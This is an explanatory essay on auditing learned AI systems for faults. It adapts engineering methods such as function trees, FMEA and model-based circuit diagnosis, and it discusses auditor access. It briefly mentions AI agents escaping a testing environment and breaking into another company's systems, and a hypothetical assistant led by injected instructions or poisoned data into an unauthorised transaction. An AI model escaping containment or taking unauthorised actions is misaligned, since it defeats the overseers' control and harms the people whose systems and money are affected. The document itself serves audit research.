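# Functional decomposition and fault localisation in auditing learned systems

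## What it means to audit a learned system for faults

Functional decomposition means dividing a system's job into smaller jobs and giving each one to a part. Engineers design most machines this way. When a machine breaks, a technician who knows what each part is for can check the parts one at a time until they find the fault. This search is called fault localisation. It is much less clear that the same method works in a learned system, where at least one part got its behaviour from training on data instead of from rules that somebody wrote. A person may know exactly what job a learned part has and still have no written account of how the part does it.

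*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets some standard. Such an audit can end with a verdict, but an audit for faults must also locate them, because a company that learns only that its system failed a test does not yet know what to repair.

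Auditors may do this work before or after anything has gone wrong. *AI Auditing and the Access Question* (Cen and Alur) distinguishes retrospective audits of past behaviour from prospective audits, which auditors run before release or on situations the system has not yet met. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) reserves "auditing" for work before release and calls the reconstruction of an incident "forensics", whose findings must survive a challenge in court or before a regulator. The distinction matters little when searching for a fault, because in either case someone has a bad output and wants to know what produced it.

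Auditors also differ in whom they answer to. Internal auditors belong to the organisation whose system they examine. Contracted auditors come from outside, but the organisation hires them and the contract sets their scope. Independent auditors have no such contract, and may work for a regulator, a university or a newspaper. Cen and Alur call these three groups internal, external and third-party auditors, but other writers call any outsider a third party, hired or not. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders tend not to find internal audits credible, partly because organisations rarely share the results. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside evaluators of the leading AI companies depend on those companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Auditors with no ties to the organisation avoid both problems but usually have the least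 access to the system.

### Function, structure, behaviour, failure and fault

An electric kettle illustrates the basic terms. Its components are the parts that a person can name, observe and replace separately, including a heating element, a lid, and a switch with a metal strip that bends when steam reaches it. Its structure is those components and the connections between them, such as the wire from the switch to the element and the channel that carries steam to the strip. Its behaviour is what it does with given inputs. When someone fills it with cold water and presses the switch, it boils the water and then clicks. A component's intended function is what the designer says it is for, which for the strip is to cut the current once the water boils.

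If the kettle keeps boiling when it should switch off, that is a failure, an observed output or action that departs from what the system ought to do. The fault is the defect that causes it. It may lie in a component (the strip has corroded), in a connection (limescale blocks the steam channel) or in the design (the channel was always too narrow). In a learned system, it may also lie in the data. Here the failure appears at the heating element, but the element works correctly, so replacing it because it is nearest the symptom would not fix the kettle.

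A component's causal role is what it actually contributes to the system's behaviour, which may differ from what its designer intended. Suppose the designer of the kettle included the lid only to keep splashes in, but the lid also holds the steam back until it reaches the strip that switches the kettle off. If the owner swaps in a vented lid that stops splashes just as well, the kettle no longer switches itself off. Someone reading the kettle's documentation would learn the lid's intended purpose and have no reason to suspect that the lid caused the fault.

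People often disagree about whether a learned system has failed because nobody has written a specification, meaning a statement of correct behaviour precise enough to judge an output right or wrong. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a tool used in American criminal justice to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The newsroom ProPublica reported that the tool's false alarms fell disproportionately on Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in each racial group. Both sides could cite the same data. Whether the tool had failed depended on the definition of fairness, and until somebody settles that definition, an auditor has no agreed failure to trace. Safety is even less well specified than fairness,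 and Vadlamani and colleagues observe that much of the work on it assumes people will recognise unsafe behaviour when they see it.

### Three levels at which a learned system divides

Take an invented service with which a large employer answers its staff's questions about leave, expenses and pensions. It has three main components:

- The retriever searches the employer's documents and returns the five passages that most resemble the question.
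- The answer writer, a language model (a network trained to produce text), drafts a reply from those passages and cites them.
- The citation checker, another model, compares each sentence of the draft with the passage it cites and holds back any sentence that the passage does not support.

An employee asks how many weeks of parental leave she can take. The service replies "sixteen", with a citation, but the right number is twenty.

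An auditor can divide this service at three levels. The widest includes people and data: the clerk who uploads new policies and removes old ones, the manager who decides which questions the service may answer, the employee who relies on the reply, and the documents themselves. The middle level is the pipeline within it, which consists of the retriever, the answer writer, the citation checker and the ordinary programs that pass text between them. The narrowest level is the inside of one network, such as the answer writer, with its weights (the numbers adjusted by training) and its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes in turning a particular input into an output).

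Designers and managers assigned functions at the levels of the service and the pipeline, including the clerk's and the checker's. These assignments have gaps, since employees may use the service in ways that nobody planned. For a learned component, the assignment also covers only what the component should do. The designer could ask the answer writer for a reply based on the passages, but training determined how it would produce one.

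Nobody assigned functions of this sort inside the answer writer. Engineers chose the number of layers, the arithmetic in each layer and the quantity that training would minimise, but they did not decide that one group of weights would deal with dates and another with quantities. If such a division of labour exists, training produced it, and somebody has to investigate the network to find it.

In the sixteen-weeks example, the clerk had uploaded the new policy, which uses the term "family leave", but had forgotten to remove the old one, which uses "parental leave". The retriever returned the passages that most resembled the question, and those came from the old policy. The answer writer reported the number correctly, and the citation checker correctly found that the passage supported the sentence. Every component worked as documented, but the employee still got the wrong answer. The fault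 lies with the leftover document, or with a design in which no component checks whether a policy is still in force.

Cases like this are the usual objection to checking parts one by one. Vadlamani and colleagues stress that a failure can arise outside the model, elsewhere in the system or where subsystems join. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when an auditor examines one piece in isolation and treats the result as a finding about the whole. One of their examples is a model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat but contributes to harm once other software lets it chain many actions together. Conversely, a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model, for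 instance on whether a company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had a stake in the conclusion, but its point about procedures seems right.

The objection counts against a decomposition that stops too early. If the auditor lists only the three components, her list will never contain the leftover policy. Including the clerk, the documents and the connections at least gives her somewhere to look for it, though she may not find it in time.

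### What an auditor may see

An auditor's access limits what she can check. With the least access, she can only send queries and read the replies. In Cen and Alur's formal description, the auditor chooses inputs x₁, …, x_N to a system f, observes the outputs f(x₁), …, f(x_N), and learns nothing else. This kind of audit takes few resources to repeat, does not require the company to hand over its algorithm or data, and does not have to be redesigned each time the developer retrains the model. But queries can sample only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so the results depend heavily on how the evaluator elicits the behaviour, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes. A worse problem for fault-finding, which Cen and Alur cite from work by Casper and colleagues, is that queries to the whole system do not let an auditor study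 its components separately.

In the parental leave case, an auditor who could only query the system could ask the question in twenty wordings, open the cited page and notice its date. She could not tell whether the new policy was missing from the collection or ranked too low to be used. The documents and logs would show which. For example, the retriever's log might show the new policy in ninth place when the system passes on only the first five passages. If the answer writer had instead received the correct passage and still written "sixteen", the logs would show that the fault was in the answer writer, but not where inside it. The auditor could then examine the weights and activations, though experiments are needed to determine whether that would help.

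These kinds of access are usually called black-box, grey-box and white-box, but sources define grey-box differently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it to mean access to the logs, prompts, document stores and records of actions that surround a model, but not to its weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* uses it to mean a partial view of the model's internals, such as some activations or the probabilities it gives to possible next words. An auditor could easily have one without the other, and the two would help her find quite different faults. Sources also differ on what access regulators have. Vadlamani and colleagues list them as having grey-box or white-box access, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a typical regulator as arriving after the event and seeing only inputs and outputs.

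Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the effect of such differences with a hypothetical incident. A financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the document store, instructions that an attacker inserted into the assistant's input, an update to the model, or weak controls on the transaction tool. The firm can compare logs and rerun the components it controls, but it cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can test for poisoned training data. A regulator with only the outputs has to build a stand-in model and draw conclusions from it with much less confidence. Some evidence may be gone before any of them starts investigating, because systems rarely save the exact text that a model was given when it produced a particular reply. Verma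 and colleagues report that poor logging and incomplete documentation are common obstacles, even though the EU's AI Act requires both logs and technical documentation for high-risk systems.

Until recently, outside evaluators had little access to models at the companies with the most capable ones. As of December 2025, most could only send queries, according to Brundage and colleagues. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. These limits seem to make it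 very hard to localise a fault with confidence.

Some companies have since given outside evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company computers and internal tools, and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand. Staff may not share customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture with the team. The last exclusion could limit an auditor who wanted to work at the level of a single network. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat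 Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

More access to a model helps with some audit questions more than others. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to carry out audit tasks, varying each network's size, its access to the audited model and the number of queries it could make. Extra queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Access to the internals was decisive, however, for catching a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. None of the tasks involved finding which part of a system caused a failure, so the same trade-offs may not apply to fault-finding.

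### The question in three parts

If designers wrote down what each component is for, an auditor would have something definite to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes something similar for the new embedded evaluators, who would set out to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. A documented function is the same sort of claim about a single component. But it may also falsely reassure the auditor when a citation checker works exactly as described and the employee still gets the wrong number.

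The next question is whether engineers' models of function and structure can be adapted to learned components. Engineers developed these models for parts like the metal strip, whose workings someone designed and can explain. A retriever or an answer writer also has an assigned job, but there is no such explanation of how it works, and its designer may be unable to say in advance which inputs it will handle badly.

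An auditor who has traced a wrong answer to the answer writer and wants to look inside that network has no list of its parts and their purposes, because nobody made one. She would have to work out the parts and their causal roles from the trained network itself, and then decide how far to trust the result.

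## How engineers describe function and structure

Engineers describe functions when they list what a new product must do, before anyone has chosen its parts, and when they take an existing product apart to work out what each part does. They use the same kinds of diagram for both, but each kind records different things, so a fault that is easy to see in one may be impossible to show in another.

### Trees, flows and parts

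The simplest kind is a function tree. The engineer puts the overall function at the top, divides it into smaller functions, and keeps dividing until each one is easy to provide. For the electric kettle, the top might be "provide boiling water", with "hold water", "heat water" and "stop heating once the water boils" below it. The tree does not show parts or connections.

A function-means tree adds the chosen solution under each function, and each solution creates new functions. If a kettle heats water with an electric element, the designer also has to supply current, keep it away from the user's hands and cut it off. A kettle heated on a gas flame doesn't need these functions. Many functions of a finished product exist only because of an earlier choice, and an outsider can use the tree to see which choice it was.

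A function structure also records what passes between the functions. Stone and Wood, in *Development of a Functional Basis for Design* (2000), describe each small function with a verb and a flow, such as "store liquid". A flow is a material, a form of energy or a signal. Their example is a power screwdriver. The engineer first draws the screwdriver as a single box, with its inputs on one side and its outputs on the other. She then follows each flow through the box and writes down every operation on it. Electricity goes through five operations before it becomes torque, and the torque goes through four more before it leaves. The force of the user's hand splits into four branches, one of which switches the device on. Finally, she joins these chains of operations into one diagram.

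Stone and Wood say the most common criticism of function structures is that two engineers can draw different ones for the same product. They propose a controlled vocabulary, the functional basis, with 32 basic functions in eight classes and a standard list of flows, and they try it on a hot-air popcorn popper. A design team that did not know the vocabulary had described the popper with 25 functions, while Stone and Wood's model used 21. The team used three verbs ("access", "capture" and "receive") where the functional basis uses only "import". It wrote "store butter" twice, where the functional basis distinguishes storing a solid from storing a liquid. It also included "heat resistors", which names a part, although a functional model should leave the choice of parts open.

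The vocabulary clearly made the model tidier, but its inventors drew the tidier version themselves. Testing whether it makes engineers agree would require several people to use it independently on the same product. Wood, Stone and colleagues later combined two independent research efforts into one larger vocabulary in *A Functional Basis for Engineering Design* (2002). Engineers often cite that version under the name of Hirtz, another of its authors.

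None of these models represents what a product actually does when that differs from what it should do. John Gero's function-behaviour-structure scheme, first published in 1990, does. Behaviour is whatever follows from the structure, and it is the only link between function and structure. The designer turns the function into expected behaviour, chooses a structure, works out or measures how that structure actually behaves, and compares the two behaviours. For the kettle, she might expect the current to stop within ten seconds of boiling. If it takes two minutes, she can change the strip, change the expectation or reconsider what the kettle is for.

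In a function analysis diagram, the blocks are physical parts and the arrows between them are labelled with functions. Blocks can also stand for users and things in the environment, and an arrow can show a harmful interaction as well as a useful one. The method first appeared in a 1997 Invention Machine Corporation patent. Aurisicchio, Bracewell and Armstrong (2013), in *The function analysis diagram*, discuss its intended benefits and how it can coexist with other functional models.

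The following table describes the kettle as a function structure and as a function analysis diagram.

| | Function structure | Function analysis diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Import human force; actuate electrical energy | User presses switch |
| Heating | Convert electrical energy to thermal energy; transmit thermal energy | Switch passes current to element; element heats water |
| Containing splashes | Stop liquid | Lid holds back splashes |
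| Switching off | Sense status signal; stop electrical energy | Channel carries steam to strip; steam bends strip; strip opens switch |
| Unplanned effects | No entry | Lid keeps steam in; limescale blocks channel (harmful) |

The function structure would suit a designer who had not yet decided how to detect boiling, because a thermometer and a steam channel would both fit "sense status signal". It would also let her compare the kettle with other products that heat a liquid. But it would not help an owner whose kettle stopped switching itself off when he fitted a vented lid. The new lid still performs the function "stop liquid", so every entry about the lid's job looks correct. The function analysis diagram can include an arrow for "lid keeps steam in", but only if somebody has noticed that the lid does this.

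### Function as output and function as purpose

Two people may use the same diagram and mean different things by "function". Bell, in *The role of functional decomposition* (2004), takes two definitions from Chittaro and Kumar. A function is a relation between input and output on the operational definition, and a relation between what the device does and what its user wants on the purposive one.

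Bell was working on the functional models used by AutoSteve, a program that simulates faults in a design and interprets the results. Most of his examples come from cars. When a driver turns the light switch to "head", the headlamps, sidelights and tail lamps should all come on. The operational definition treats this as a relation between a switch position and a set of lamps, so a tail lamp that stays dark breaks the relation. Under the purposive definition, there are at least two functions. The headlamps light the road, while the sidelights and tail lamps make the car visible to others, so a dead tail lamp affects only the second function.

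Purposes help an analyst judge how serious a failure is. Losing main beam is less serious than losing all headlamps, because the driver can continue on dipped headlamps, which also light the road. But an analyst who looks only at purposes may miss some failures. A single lit headlamp does not achieve any purpose in Bell's model, so the software may overlook a headlamp that comes on by itself. In a companion report, *Hierarchy and function* (2004), Bell points out that this headlamp could dazzle oncoming drivers or drain the battery.

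Conversely, an analyst who looks only at inputs and outputs may miss a failure of purpose like the one in the parental leave case.

Bell's own definition combines the two by treating a function as the device's purpose expressed in terms of its properties. Structure is then what is inside the device, behaviour is what happens inside it, function is what happens at its surface, and purpose is the goal it serves outside. For the kettle, "the current is off once the water has boiled" would be a function and "nobody has to watch the kettle" would be a purpose. Bell admits that the line between function and behaviour depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. Buzzing is the whole purpose of a buzzer on a workbench, but in a car it is only one part of the seat-belt warning.

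Bell also doubts that listing the functions of individual components helps much with failure analysis. Suppose a wire's function is to conduct electricity. If the wire shorts to ground, the lamp goes out, but the wire still conducts, so it still performs its function. The analyst could redefine the function as "conduct current to the left headlamp", and then the wire would count as having failed. But anyone who knows how wires behave, and what this one now touches, can already work out that the lamp will go dark. Bell concludes that the useful knowledge is about structure and the ways components can misbehave, and that functional labels may even hide it.

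He is probably right about car wiring, but his argument assumes that somebody can describe how each part behaves, both when it works and when it breaks. Usually nobody can do that for a learned component, so its intended function may be the best description an auditor has.

### From functions to possible failures

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a systematic way to identify how a product could fail before it does. The American armed forces formalised it in 1949. According to *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025), it has since spread to aerospace, car making, general manufacturing and healthcare. Engineers can start an FMEA from the product's functions early in the design, or from its parts once the design is fairly complete.

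To start from the functions, she takes each one and asks whether it could be absent, partial, excessive, intermittent or unintended. Two of the kettle's functions produce ten possible failures:

| | Heat the water | Cut the current once the water boils |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The water stays cold | The kettle boils dry |
| Partial | The water warms but never boils | The current stops, but only after several minutes |
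| Excessive | The water boils so hard that it spits from the spout | The switch cuts the current and will not reset |
| Intermittent | Heating stops whenever a loose wire moves | The kettle switches off on some days only |
| Unintended | The element comes on while the kettle is empty | The current stops while the water is still cool |

She then looks for the cause and effect of each failure. Younus and colleagues reproduce an example from a car industry standard about the motor that raises and lowers a car window. The motor converts electrical energy into mechanical energy. Inside it, a commutation system carries current between pairs of coils, and a part called the brush card body holds the carbon brushes in position. If the brush card body bends, the commutation system intermittently connects the wrong coils, and the motor turns too slowly and weakly. In the table for the commutation system,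 the wrong connection is the failure mode, the bent part is its cause and the weak motor is its effect. In a table for the brush card body, the bending would be the failure mode. Engineers can therefore link the tables into a chain from a small defect to something the driver notices.

To decide which failures to deal with first, engineers often give each one a risk priority number, which is the product of scores for its severity, how often its cause is likely to occur, and how likely it is to go unnoticed. Very different failures can get the same number. A rare disaster scoring 10, 2 and 3 gets 60, and so does a frequent nuisance scoring 3, 10 and 2. The scores can also depend on one another. Bell observes that when a warning function fails, other failures become harder to detect.

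The way an engineer combines small functions into larger ones also affects which failures the analysis finds. If she defines a room as lit when the ceiling lamp *or* the wall lamp is on, the room still counts as lit when one lamp fails, so the analysis reports nothing. If she defines a car's dipped beam as working when the left headlamp *and* the right headlamp are on, a single dead headlamp counts as a failure. But the analysis misses a single headlamp that comes on unexpectedly, because one headlamp alone does not count as the function happening. Bell suggests giving each output its own consequences for unexpected operation. He also wants a way to record partial success, such as when a warning lamp comes on but the horn that should accompany it stays silent.

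FMEA can cover only the functions and failures that the engineers doing it think of. Younus and colleagues report that engineers often identify failures by brainstorming, that the results are speculative for new technologies with no record of failure, and that the method often misses unexpected interactions between components. An FMEA of the service's three components could miss an interaction like the one involving the leftover leave policy.

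### Using records of past failures

Brainstorming depends on the participants' experience. The function-failure method is meant to supply some of that experience from records, on the hypothesis that parts with similar functions tend to fail in similar ways. *A Framework for Creating a Function-Based Design Tool for Failure Mode Identification* (Arunajadai, Stone and Tumer, 2002) describes how the method works.

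The engineer makes two matrices. The first, EC, has a row for every function and a column for every component, with a 1 where the component performs the function and a 0 elsewhere. The second, CF, has a row for every component and a column for every type of failure, with a 1 where the component has failed in that way. Multiplying them gives a third matrix:

EF = EC × CF

Each entry in EF is the number of components that perform a particular function and have failed in a particular way. If three lids perform the function "stop liquid" and two have yielded (bent permanently), the entry for "stop liquid" and "yielding" is 2. The method needs standard names for functions and failures, since otherwise two engineers might record the same event in different rows or columns. Arunajadai and colleagues take the function names from the functional basis and the failure names from a classification by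 Collins, who had earlier helped develop a list of 105 mechanical functions for recording helicopter failures.

They applied the method to fifteen products, including a coffee grinder, a sander and a popcorn popper, and obtained a matrix of 71 functions and 25 types of failure. A designer whose new product has to "stop liquid" can look up that row and find corrosive wear, deformation by force, and yielding. The row for "secure solid", which is mostly about fasteners, lists twelve types of failure, including several kinds of heat damage to fasteners near hot parts.

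This gives an inexperienced designer a starting point, but the list depends on which products were examined. Arunajadai and colleagues explain that yielding appears under "stop liquid" mainly because most of the lids they examined were plastic, so yielding may matter less to someone designing a steel lid. The multiplication also discards information, because if a component has two functions, the matrix counts each of its failures against both, even when the failure affected only one. The list also would not have helped anyone anticipate the problem with the vented kettle lid, which was neither worn nor bent but failed to perform a function that nobody had recorded.

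Stone and colleagues (2005), in *Linking Product Functionality to Historic Failures to Improve Failure Analysis in Design*, used failure records from Bell 206 helicopters to find out how detailed functional descriptions should be. They compared two ways of entering the records and found that more detailed functional models made the collection more robust. Designers could then get useful results from it even with a broad description of a new product. Anyone who starts such a collection should therefore record failures in detail, even if later users will have only a rough idea of their design.

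Engineers have reason to expect similar mechanical parts to fail in similar ways, because the parts face similar physical conditions. For example, lids that hold back liquid all spend time in contact with it. Two learned components that do the same job may have much less in common.

### When engineers disagree about function

All of these methods depend on someone's description of what the parts are for. *Variations in functional decomposition for an existing product* reports an experiment on how much such descriptions vary. Twenty design engineers with the same education analysed the same hydraulic pump and drew a function tree of it. They worked either from the pump itself, with part of its casing removed, or from a maintenance drawing of its cross-section.

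Even in such a uniform group, the trees differed greatly in accuracy, completeness and depth. The engineers wrote both goals and behaviour as functions. Many thought of a function as a verb followed by a noun but did not use that form consistently. The researchers also ran the experiment with 18 engineers at another university.

This was a small study of a single product, and the engineers were analysing someone else's design. Some of the variation probably came from misunderstanding the pump rather than from different ideas about function. The original designers might have agreed more closely. But an auditor who has to work out a system's functions for herself is in much the same position, and should expect another competent auditor to produce a different tree.

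She should also be careful with other people's documents. A manufacturer might give the function of the kettle's switch mechanism as "prevent overheating". If that is a goal, she should test whether the kettle can overheat in any circumstances, including when it is empty. If it is shorthand for cutting the current when steam reaches the strip, she only needs to supply some steam. An empty kettle produces no steam, so the mechanism could pass the steam test and fail the overheating test. Describing the citation checker's function as "checks citations" is ambiguous in the same way. Likewise, if two teams decompose the same system differently, that does not mean either has made a mistake.

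Engineers use "function" in several senses and have not settled on how to handle the ambiguity. Vermaas (2011), in *Accepting Ambiguity of Engineering Functional Descriptions*, considers four approaches. Two would find or impose a single meaning, which would make descriptions interchangeable but go against the way engineers work. The other two stay closer to that practice, and Vermaas explores the option of accepting the ambiguity. *Supporting design knowledge exchange by converting models of functional decomposition* (2011) likewise treats the ambiguity as an obstacle to exchanging design knowledge, but also examines the benefits of letting different concepts of function coexist.

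Even if engineers don't all agree on a definition of function, an auditor can ask the developer to state separately, for each component, what goes in, what should come out and what purpose the output serves. She can also ask for a diagram of the actual parts and connections, and use it to look for effects that do not appear in any list of functions.

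## How knowing the intended behaviour narrows the search for a fault

An engineer who knows what each component should do can often find the fault in a device she has never seen. She works out what output to expect from every component, measures the outputs she can, and asks which broken components would explain any differences between the two. This method is called model-based diagnosis, and in the 1980s researchers wrote programs that apply it to electronic circuits.

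Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, contrasts this approach with diagnosis from experience, which relies on knowing what has usually gone wrong before. The function-failure method, with its records of bent lids, depends on experience. Model-based diagnosis needs neither such records nor a list of the ways a part can break. If a multiplier's output isn't the product of its inputs, the multiplier is broken, and the engineer can find out why later.

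### From a wrong output to a list of suspects

de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, explain their method with a small circuit of three multipliers and two adders. The inputs are A = 3, B = 2, C = 2, D = 3 and E = 3.

| Component | Correct behaviour | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| M1 (multiplier) | X = A × C | 6 |
| M2 (multiplier) | Y = B × D | 6 |
| M3 (multiplier) | Z = C × E | 6 |
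| A1 (adder) | F = X + Y | 12 |
| A2 (adder) | G = Y + Z | 12 |

The engineer reads the two outputs, F and G. Both should be 12, but F is 10. She has not yet measured X, Y or Z, which lie inside the circuit.

If M1, M2 and A1 were all working, F would be 12, as predicted. F is not 12, so at least one of the three is broken.

G is correct, but she can still use it to narrow the search. If M1 and A1 are working, X is 6, and because F is 10, Y must be 4. If M3 and A2 are also working, Z is 6 and G should be 4 + 6 = 10. But G is 12, so A1, A2, M1 and M3 cannot all be working.

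Reiter gives this reasoning a general form. He writes SD for the description of the system, OBS for the observations, and AB(c) for "component c is abnormal". Each rule in SD applies only to a component that is not abnormal, as in "if M1 is not abnormal, X = A × C". He then defines three terms:

- A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working. In symbols, {c₁, …, cₖ} is a conflict set if SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c₁), …, ¬AB(cₖ)} is inconsistent.
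- A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. It is minimal if no smaller set within it does the same.
- A diagnosis is a minimal set of components such that the observations make sense if everything in the set is abnormal and everything else is normal.

Reiter proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. Every conflict set contains at least one broken component, so a diagnosis must name at least one component from each.

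The circuit has two minimal conflict sets, {A1, M1, M2} and {A1, A2, M1, M3}. A1 and M1 belong to both, so {A1} and {M1} are each a diagnosis. M2 belongs only to the first, so it must be combined with a component from the second. Since A1 and M1 are each enough alone, the only other diagnoses are {A2, M2} and {M2, M3}.

The engineer also learns what each suspected part must have done. If A1 is the only broken part, it added 6 and 6 and output 10. If M1 is the only broken part, it multiplied 3 by 2 and output 4. If both parts in {A2, M2} are broken, M2 output 4 instead of 6, which made F too low, and A2 happened to output 2 more than the sum of its inputs, which hid M2's error at G.

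Logic alone has not narrowed the search much. Five components can be working or broken in 32 combinations, and 27 of those still fit the readings, because a broken component might do anything. Preferring minimal explanations reduces the 27 combinations to four. This preference assumes that components rarely fail, and it is sensible when that is true.

### Choosing the next measurement

The engineer could now open the circuit and measure X, Y or Z. De Kleer and Williams choose between such measurements by calculating how much uncertainty each is likely to leave. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

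H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that diagnosis i is correct. Entropy is zero when one diagnosis is certain and highest when all are equally likely. For each possible measurement, the program calculates the entropy that would remain after each result, weights it by that result's probability, and adds up the weighted values. It then picks the measurement with the lowest total.

Suppose each component has a 1% chance of being broken, independently of the others. A double fault is then about a hundred times less likely than a single one. If only the four minimal diagnoses are counted, the engineer starts with 1.08 bits of uncertainty. The table gives the value each diagnosis predicts at each point.

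| Diagnosis | Probability | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A1} | 0.495 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| {M1} | 0.495 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| {A2, M2} | 0.005 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| {M2, M3} | 0.005 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Expected uncertainty left | | 0.08 bits | 1.00 bits | 1.04 bits |

She should measure X, because the two most likely diagnoses predict different values for it. If X is 4, only {M1} remains. If X is 6, {M1} is ruled out and the other three remain. Any other value would rule out all four, and she would have to consider larger sets that include M1, such as {A1, M1}.

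By the same calculation, the best place to measure in a chain of components is usually the middle. De Kleer and Williams take four inverters in a row, each of which turns a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1. If the final output is wrong and each inverter is equally likely to be the cause, the best place to measure is halfway along. If the first inverter is two and a half times as likely to fail as each of the others, the best place is straight after it.

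The most likely diagnosis can still be wrong. De Kleer and Williams test their program on the five-component circuit with two faults, in M2 and A2, whose effects cancel out at G. After measuring X and getting 6, the program gives {A1} a probability of 94%. They suggest elsewhere that an engineer might stop at around 90%, or later if a mistake would be serious. An engineer who stopped here would replace A1, a working adder. The program goes on to measure Y and gets 4, which proves that M2 and at least one other component are broken. After measuring Z, it gives {A2, M2} a probability of 97%.

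The 94% was reasonable if faults are rare and independent. It would have been much too high if a single cause had damaged both M2 and A2.

### What the method takes for granted

The method assumes that each component has a known correct behaviour, that the description includes every connection, and that the design itself is right. De Kleer and Williams say that they are dealing with correctly designed equipment that no longer matches its design.

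The assumption about design is easy to overlook. Under Reiter's definition, if the observations agree with the description, the only diagnosis is the empty set, meaning that nothing is broken. An auditor would get this result in the parental leave case, where every component worked as documented.

The description must also include every place where a fault could be. Hamscher and Davis (1987), in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, describe a circuit board that fails because one of its metal tracks has cracked. If the description lists only the chips, a program can never identify the track as the fault. But listing every transistor on a chip is of little use if the engineer can only replace the whole chip. They suggest including as much detail as the possible repairs require.

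Components that remember earlier inputs or work only intermittently are also harder to diagnose, and De Kleer and Williams exclude them. Hamscher and Davis explain that memory is difficult because its contents can be hidden. For example, a chip that stores 1,024 one-bit words shows only one at a time, so the other 1,023 are hidden. When an engineer cannot see what a component had stored, several explanations may fit everything she observes, and she cannot choose between them by reasoning alone.

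### When the diagram leaves out a connection

Davis (1983), in *Diagnosis via Causal Reasoning*, shows what can happen when the list of connections is incomplete. His program examined a circuit that adds six-digit binary numbers using six smaller adders, called slices. Each slice handles one digit and passes any carry to the next. Given 21 + 19, the circuit produced 36 instead of 40. Assuming a single component had failed, the program found three suspects: slice 1, slice 2 and an input wire to slice 2. A second test, 1 + 19, produced 4 instead of 20. The suspects were then slice 4 and one of its input wires, neither of which was a suspect in the first test.

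The program treated this contradiction as a sign that one of its assumptions was false. It dropped the assumption that the wiring diagram was complete and looked for a bridge, an accidental connection made by a splash of solder between neighbouring pins. In this type of circuit, a bridge between a wire carrying 0 and a wire carrying 1 pulls both to 0. The program therefore looked for a pair of suspects, one from each list, in which each had wrongly read 0 in one test while the other correctly read 0.

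Two possible bridges fitted the evidence, but a second diagram, showing the chips' positions on the board, ruled out both because the pins they would have joined were not neighbours. The program then searched inside the slices and found four more possible bridges, two of them between neighbouring pins. Testing the additions 0 + 4 and 4 + 0 ruled out one of those two and confirmed the other.

This is one worked example, with tests that Davis chose by hand and a simplified rule about where bridges occur, so it is not evidence of how often the program would succeed. But it does show that a connection missing from the description can make working parts appear faulty. A program that allowed several faults at once might not have detected the contradiction, and could have taken slice 2 from the first list and slice 4 from the second and reported both as broken. Hamscher and Davis advise that when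 several independent faults seem to be the only explanation, the engineer should look for a simpler one in a different description of the device.

Davis (1984), in *Diagnostic Reasoning Based on Structure and Behavior*, proposes a troubleshooting strategy that starts by assuming the fewest kinds of connection between components and adds others only when those cannot explain the results. If the description included every way one component could affect another, through heat and electrical interference as well as wires, almost any component could be responsible for almost any failure, and the description would no longer narrow the search. Davis suggests considering single failures and bridges first, then signals flowing the wrong way, multiple failures, timing errors, assembly errors and finally design errors.

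The physical layout helped because the bridge joined two points that were close together on the board but far apart in the functional diagram. Similarly, a function structure shows no connection between the kettle's lid and its switch, though the same steam reaches both.

Later researchers tried to diagnose faults without first completing the diagram. *Diagnosis with Incomplete Models* extends the method to systems with missing connections and demonstrates it on a logic circuit with a hidden interaction. Kuhn and de Kleer consider machines such as printers and food processing plants, where several components handle the same object and may ruin it together even if none does noticeable damage alone. They call this an interaction fault. An engineer can use it to record that a combination of components is harmful without modelling exactly how they cause the damage.

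### Whether function explains a failure better than mechanism

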